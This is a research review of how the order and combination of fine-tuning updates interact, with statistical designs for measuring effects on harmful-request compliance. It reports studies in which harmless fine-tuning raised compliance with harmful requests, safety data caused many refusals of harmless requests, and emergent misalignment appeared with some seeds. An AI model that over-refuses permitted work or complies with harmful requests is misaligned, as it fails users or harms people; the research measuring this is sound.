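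Most fine-tuning also uses an optimizer that the formula does not cover, usually AdamW. AdamW moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. An early gradient stays in this average for more steps than a late one, so a gradient's position affects how much it contributes. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated that the first gradient in a 16-step window can have about eight times the effect of the last by the end of the window. As a result, halving the learning rate cuts the effect of order to about half, not to the quarter that the formula predicts.

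Changing the order of the training examples can reverse a comparison between two datasets. Sweeney fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random shuffles for each. The average losses of the two mixtures were close. Comparing one shuffle of each would have ranked the mixtures in the opposite order to their averages 16.5% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 43.7% at the highest. Data order may be one reason why emergent misalignment appears with one random seed and not another in several open models, though those experiments did not isolate its effect.

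The order of training leaves a trace in the weights. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) used the Lie bracket to tell which of two models had been trained in which order, and was correct in 92% of cases across four language models after one training step on each dataset. The trace faded with further training.

### Swapping the stages of fine-tuning

In full-length experiments, the most obvious effect of order is forgetting. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned in four stages for customer support. A model trained only to classify what customers want scored 99.5 on that task. The four-stage model scored 25.9 when classification was the first stage and 98.9 when it was the last. LoRA reduced the forgetting, raising the score to 78.6 when classification came first.

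One way to separate forgetting from other effects of order is to compare the last task's score with that of a model trained on that task alone. Forgetting happens after a stage has finished, so it can't affect the last stage. If the two scores are close, the earlier stages neither helped nor hindered learning of the last task. When classification came last, it scored within 0.6 points of the model trained for it alone, so nearly the whole effect of order on this task was forgetting.

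The order of training matters for reasons beyond forgetting when an early stage changes what the model can learn from a later one. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a student model that became much stronger through reinforcement learning but was then damaged by distillation, in which it learned from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. The student generates its own training examples in both methods, so the earlier stage changes the next stage's data as well as the model's weights. A landscape in which each update is fixed can't represent this.

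Later stages can also bring back abilities that seemed lost. In *ACLArena* (2026), a model's score on factual search questions fell from 45.2 to 14.6 after training on online shopping tasks, then rose to 33.5 after training on following instructions. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports a similar recovery in models that handle images and text. Average performance on tasks not used in training fell from 0.76 to 0.63 after a counting task, then returned to 0.74 after a task with medical images. It also recovered when another task followed the counting task instead. The later training data did not teach the lost abilities directly, so the models had probably kept much of what those abilities needed.

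Other changes of order made less difference. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports an average score of 86.25% for training on harmlessness and then helpfulness, and 82.09% for the reverse. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025), the question-answering score was 70.5 with one order of two stages, 70.4 with the other, and 70.3 when the stages alternated. According to the paper, each stage changes only its own adapter weights, so a later stage can't overwrite an earlier one. The order could still matter in principle, because the first set of weights can change the gradient for the second.

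### Order and safety

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral and a Llama model on three harmless tasks in all six possible orders. The tasks were writing code, summarising news in German and answering science questions. In every order, the final model complied with more harmful requests than the original had. Much of the difference between orders depended on which task came last. The order of training therefore affected compliance with harmful requests, which none of the tasks aimed to change.

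They also tried mixing 500 safety examples into each stage. Training on suitable responses to these examples lowered Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 51.1 points below the original model's, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Training it instead to match the original model's predictions on the same examples lowered compliance by only 5.4 points, with 5.1 points more unnecessary refusals.

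Safety training does not always fade so easily. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models to use simulated tools safely, for instance by checking medical records before changing a patient's dose. Training for helpfulness followed. Plaut measured persistence as

[Safety(S then H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. The result is 1 if the later training removes none of the gain and 0 if it removes all of it. The average was 84%. If helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1 and safety training alone gave 2, a model trained on safety and then helpfulness would score 1.84.

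The top line of Plaut's formula is the effect of safety training when helpfulness training is also present. Subtracting the effect of safety training on the original model would give ε for this order of training. Persistence measures forgetting instead. To measure the effect of order, one would compare the same score after S then H and after H then S.

Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap in this setting, so that a model trained for safety is already close to a good solution for helpfulness. The two studies also define safety differently: Ruellan and Benavides-Prado counted compliance with harmful requests, while most of Plaut's tasks were legitimate requests that a careless model could carry out dangerously.

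A developer who has all the datasets at the start can avoid much of this problem by training on them together. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) compared nine training schedules on two small GPT-2 models. Schedules that trained on the tasks together had about ten times the worst-task accuracy of schedules that finished one task before starting the next.

### Ruggedness over combinations of updates

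Nobody appears to have measured ruggedness over combinations of fine-tuning updates, but researchers could do so using some existing merges, with little or no new training. Kim and Wang's eight CLIP updates are the best candidate because their 247 merged models, the eight single-update models and the base make up all 256 combinations. Researchers would need to rebuild the merges with every update at a fixed strength and run the same tests on all of them.

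This would give a complete landscape for each test, with 1,792 four-model squares to check for reciprocal sign epistasis and 40,320 orders in which to add the updates. A completely random landscape of this size would have about 28 peaks on average, and an additive one would have one. Counting the peaks would therefore show roughly where the updates lie between the two. Because CLIP recognises images, the landscape would describe side effects on other image tasks, not harmful answers.

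The merges of public language models by Hitit and colleagues are less suitable, despite involving 12 updates for each base model. Every merge contains an even number of updates, so no two differ by just one update, and each update is weaker in merges that contain more of them. The 49-model grids of Zhu, Li and Cai could show which of their pairs of updates have sign epistasis. But each grid covers only two updates, so it can't show whether adding a third would open a way around the conflict.

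## How many models and test prompts would a reliable measurement need?

Calculating ε for every pair of ten updates, starting from the base model, takes 56 models: the base, ten with one update and 45 with two. A complete landscape takes 1,024 models, one for each combination of updates, including the base with none.

Building these models by merging takes little compute, because ten training runs supply all the updates and each combination then needs only addition. Most of the compute goes to testing the merged models. Joint training needs a new run for every combination. Each dataset belongs to half of the combinations, so a complete landscape would train on it 512 times instead of once.

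### Prompts and seeds

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to about 10% of prompts, and we test it on n independent prompts. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/n), or 0.3/√n. ε combines four such rates. If their errors are independent and equally large, ε has four times the variance of one rate, so its standard error is twice as large, or 0.6/√n. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 3,600 prompts per model, or 14,400 answers for one pair of updates. Even then, the 95% interval extends about 2 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

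For the same precision, a third-order term needs 7,200 prompts per model and a fifth-order term 28,800, because they combine more rates.

Averaging over backgrounds, as the Walsh expansion does, takes far fewer answers per pair. With ten updates, each pair occurs in 256 backgrounds. If we spread the same 14,400 answers over all 1,024 models, about 14 each, we can estimate the average interaction for each of the 45 pairs with a standard error of one point. But these averages could hide a large interaction that occurs only in the base model.

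Giving every model the same prompts usually helps too. Some prompts draw harmful answers from almost any model, and this shared part largely cancels in ε. If the results of any two models on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the number of prompts needed falls from 3,600 to 1,800. This requires calculating ε for each prompt and basing the error on the spread of those values. Zhu does something equivalent by repeatedly resampling 60 prompts while keeping each prompt's results from all the models together. Using only 60 prompts can work because Zhu compares probabilities instead of counting harmful answers, although some of the resulting intervals were still several points wide.

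Adding new prompts improves precision more than collecting more answers to the same prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, 100 answers to each of 36 prompts measure a model's rate only as precisely as one answer to each of 173 prompts.

More prompts also can't remove the variation between training seeds. Suppose ε varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and we measure it in each seed with a standard error of 1 point. The 95% interval for the average is about ±10 points with three seeds and ±4 with six. With one seed, we can't calculate this interval.

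*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* shows that repeated runs can reveal effects that single runs miss. Its author, Biswa Sengupta, first ran each combination once and estimated the noise by assuming that most effects were zero. By that estimate, only three of the five design choices had effects that stood out from the noise. Repeated runs showed that the real noise was about a sixth of the estimate, so a fourth choice and several interactions stood out as well.

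### Noise looks like ruggedness

In *Unbiased inference of the fitness landscape ruggedness from imprecise fitness estimates*, Song and Zhang (2021) compared simulated landscapes with and without measurement error. The error inflated all eight measures of ruggedness, by different amounts. Song and Zhang conclude that published biological landscapes probably look more rugged than they are, and they advise at least three replicates, which make it possible to correct the bias.

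In the extreme case where ten updates had no effect, the measured differences between the 1,024 models would be pure noise. That noise alone would produce a House of Cards landscape with about 93 peaks (ignoring ties) and reciprocal sign epistasis in a third of its squares.

The problem is milder when an update has a small real effect. Suppose an update always raises the harmful-answer rate by 1 point, and we measure each model's rate with a standard error of 1 point. The update will appear to lower the rate in about 24% of comparisons, which looks like sign epistasis.

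The bias can be small when effects are large relative to the noise. When Huang and colleagues added noise to simulated NK landscapes, the share of reciprocal sign epistasis rose only from 18.9% to 19.8% at the highest noise level they tried. Deleting half of the genotypes had a larger effect on a different measure, cutting the accessibility of the highest peak from 0.67 to 0.32, because many uphill paths had lost a step.

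Overall ruggedness may still be easier to estimate than any particular interaction. *Ecological landscapes guide the assembly of optimal microbial communities* reports good estimates from as little as 0.1% of the possible combinations of species, and these estimates still help predict the success of a search when the data are noisy. This doesn't contradict Song and Zhang, since a measure that is too high for every landscape can still rank them correctly. Ten updates have only 1,024 possible combinations, though, so 0.1% would be about one model, which is too few to estimate ruggedness.

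### Rounding errors

Rounding can also create an interaction. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Suppose an activation is 1.000 in the base model, 1.010 with either update alone and 1.020 with both, so that ε is 0. In bfloat16 these values become 1.0000, 1.0078, 1.0078 and 1.0234, and ε becomes 0.0078.

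Rounding error made up between 75% and 90% of Zhu's first estimate of how much new interaction each layer of a merged model creates. The error was about equal for every pair of updates, so it also hid a real difference between two pairs. They appeared to create nearly the same amount of interaction in bfloat16, but in the more precise float32 format one created almost twice as much as the other. Weakening the updates increases the share of the estimate that is rounding error, because it shrinks the interaction but leaves the error roughly unchanged.

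Rounding can also erase part of an update during merging. Near 0.5, bfloat16 numbers are at least 0.002 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 may leave it unchanged. Merging and running the models in float32 avoids most of this loss.

### Testing only some combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of combinations. For three updates, A, B and C, one might test only the four models with an odd number of updates: 100, 010, 001 and 111. In these models, C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent. Testing them, however many times, therefore cannot separate the average effect of C from an interaction between A and B.

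Larger designs move this confusion to higher-order interactions. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that a "resolution V" design separates single effects and pairwise interactions from one another, which suits landscapes without interactions among three or more updates. For ten updates, this takes 128 models instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. Sengupta's 16 combinations of five design choices form such a design. The model with all five had the lowest loss of the 16, but one choice had almost no average benefit. We can't tell from these 16 models whether removing that choice would have improved the best model, because none has exactly four choices. The design would also miss a harm that occurred only in an untested combination.

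Regression on low-order terms fits single effects and pairs to whatever combinations are available and assumes that higher-order interactions are negligible. Kell and Roberts argue that three pairwise interactions can approximate a three-way interaction reasonably well. A simple calculation supports them, but only for small groups of updates. Suppose the rate of harm is 100% when k particular updates are all present and zero otherwise, and we fit single effects and pairs to the complete landscape.

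| Updates needed for harm | Predicted rate with all of them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 5% |

If the data came only from the base, single updates and pairs, the prediction would be 0% in every row. Unbalanced samples are also a problem, because the effects of omitted interactions can end up in the estimates for the included terms. Otwinowski and Plotkin (2014) warned biologists about such regressions in *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis*.

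Sparse recovery allows interactions of any order but assumes that only a few Walsh coefficients are large. Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues (2021), in *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*, found that the five largest coefficients explained more than 80% of the variance in each of four bacterial landscapes. Their method trains a neural network on the measured genotypes while penalising the sum of the absolute values of its predictions' Walsh coefficients. On a protein with 8,192 variants, an ordinary network needed up to three times as many measurements to predict equally well.

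Aghazadeh and colleagues say the number of samples their large-scale version needs grows with the number of important coefficients, not with the number of genotypes. But these samples are queries to the trained network, which take very little compute, and not new laboratory measurements. Sparse methods can also report interactions that do not exist. On an *E. coli* landscape, a standard sparse regression found two of the three largest effects and a false third-order interaction.

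The assumption that only a few interactions matter fails for the kind of harm a developer might fear most. If only the model with all ten updates is harmful, all 1,024 Walsh coefficients are equally large. Brookes and colleagues describe this as an uncertainty principle: a landscape in which a few genotypes stand out can't also have only a few important interactions. They add that a curved measurement scale tends to cause the same problem. If the developer measures effects from the base model instead, the harm is a single tenth-order term, but finding it requires testing the one model with all ten updates.

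### Predicting the results of joint training

Because joint training takes so much compute, researchers have built surrogate models, which predict the result of training on one set of datasets from the results for others. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) tested an additive one in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*. They trained models on a target task together with random groups of candidate tasks, then gave each candidate task one score and predicted the target's loss by adding the scores. Across 16 target tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.8. Eight training runs or fewer per candidate task were enough, whereas the total number of runs needed to fit every pair grows with the square of the number of tasks.

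This is good evidence that additive predictions are useful, but it concerns only ranks, so it doesn't show that interactions are small. Li, Nguyen and Zhang also used groups of a fixed size for each fit. If every group has five tasks, every group has ten pairs, so an equal interaction in every pair shifts all the results by the same amount. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) proves a more general version of this for mixtures of training data. Even when the mixtures vary in size, the average interaction can't be distinguished from an effect of the number of datasets. The results can show only that some pairs interact more than others.

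More flexible surrogates often predict better. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 on one dataset, against 0.35 for the additive method, but only a modest gain on another. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) predict the result for each group of tasks from the results for similar groups. Their predictions of the effect of leaving out one task correlated 25% more strongly with the actual effect than earlier methods' predictions did.

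Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, express the result as a sum of products, with one factor for each group of training examples. A product of ten factors can represent a tenth-order interaction with only 20 numbers. They compared this method with simpler surrogates on an artificial reasoning task built to contain strong interactions, and on fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music. For the reasoning task, they trained on 1,024 of nearly 17 million possible subsets.

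| Surrogate | Variance explained, reasoning task | Variance explained, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 33% | 58% |
| Single effects and pairs | 65% | 57% |
| Sum of products | 91% | 67% |

Pairwise terms helped greatly in the artificial task but not in fine-tuning. Products did help in fine-tuning, which suggests that higher-order interactions matter there, though results varied considerably between samples of subsets. Pairwise interactions may still be present in fine-tuning, because a surrogate with many terms and few training runs easily fits noise. *A helps B while B hurts A* likewise found that pairwise terms improved some predictions without consistently improving the choice of datasets.

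Some methods avoid most of the training runs. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses the base model's gradients to estimate, in seconds, the result of fine-tuning on a group of datasets. Zhang, Duan and Zhang use a similar shortcut and report average approximation errors of 0.4% to 2.4%. The shortcut depends on the model's outputs changing almost linearly during fine-tuning. In Hidekel and Raviv's CLIP experiment, however, slopes at the base model hardly predicted an update's effect after other fine-tuning, which is a reason to check such estimates against real runs before using them to measure interactions.

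### A design for six updates

Suppose a base model complies with about 10% of harmful requests, and a developer wants to know whether six ordinary adapters, for tasks such as coding and summarising, have additive effects on compliance. Six adapters have only 64 combinations, so the developer can test them all and needn't assume that high-order interactions are absent.

| Models | Number | Purpose |
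|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | Reference |
| One update, five seeds | 30 | Separate effects |
| Two to six updates merged, five seeds | 285 | Interactions of every order |
| All six merged, with one replaced by a random change of equal length, five seeds | 30 | Effect of length alone |
| Joint training on all six datasets, five seeds | 5 | Whether the merged result carries over |
| Equally long training on one dataset, five seeds | 5 | Effect of longer training alone |

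This takes 40 training runs. The developer adds the updates at full strength in float32 and uses the same judge and prompt format throughout. All models from the same seed answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each seed has a different set. Each combination is therefore tested on 5,000 prompts in total, enough to measure ε for any pair of updates added to the base model with a standard error below 1 point.

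The base model needs more test prompts because any error in its rate is multiplied by five in the additive prediction for all six updates. That prediction is the sum of the six single-update rates minus five times the base rate. Testing the base model on 5,000 prompts per seed instead of 1,000 cuts the standard error of the comparison between prediction and result from 2.4 to about 1.5 points. The whole experiment then needs 380,000 graded answers.

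Before testing any merged model, the developer should choose the scale of measurement and decide which results would count against additivity. One such result would be a difference of at least 5 points between a six-update merge's score and the additive prediction, with a 95% interval across the five seeds that excludes zero. If the difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, that interval is about ±5 points, so the test would probably miss a much smaller difference.

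Positive and negative interactions might cancel in the six-update merge, so the developer should also fit an additive model to all 64 rates in each seed. Simulated additive landscapes with the same number of prompts show how large the fit's errors would be from noise alone. If the errors were larger than in 95% of the simulations in at least three of the five seeds, that would be evidence against additivity, even if the six-update merge matched its prediction. If the effects were additive, this would happen by chance less than once in 800 experiments.
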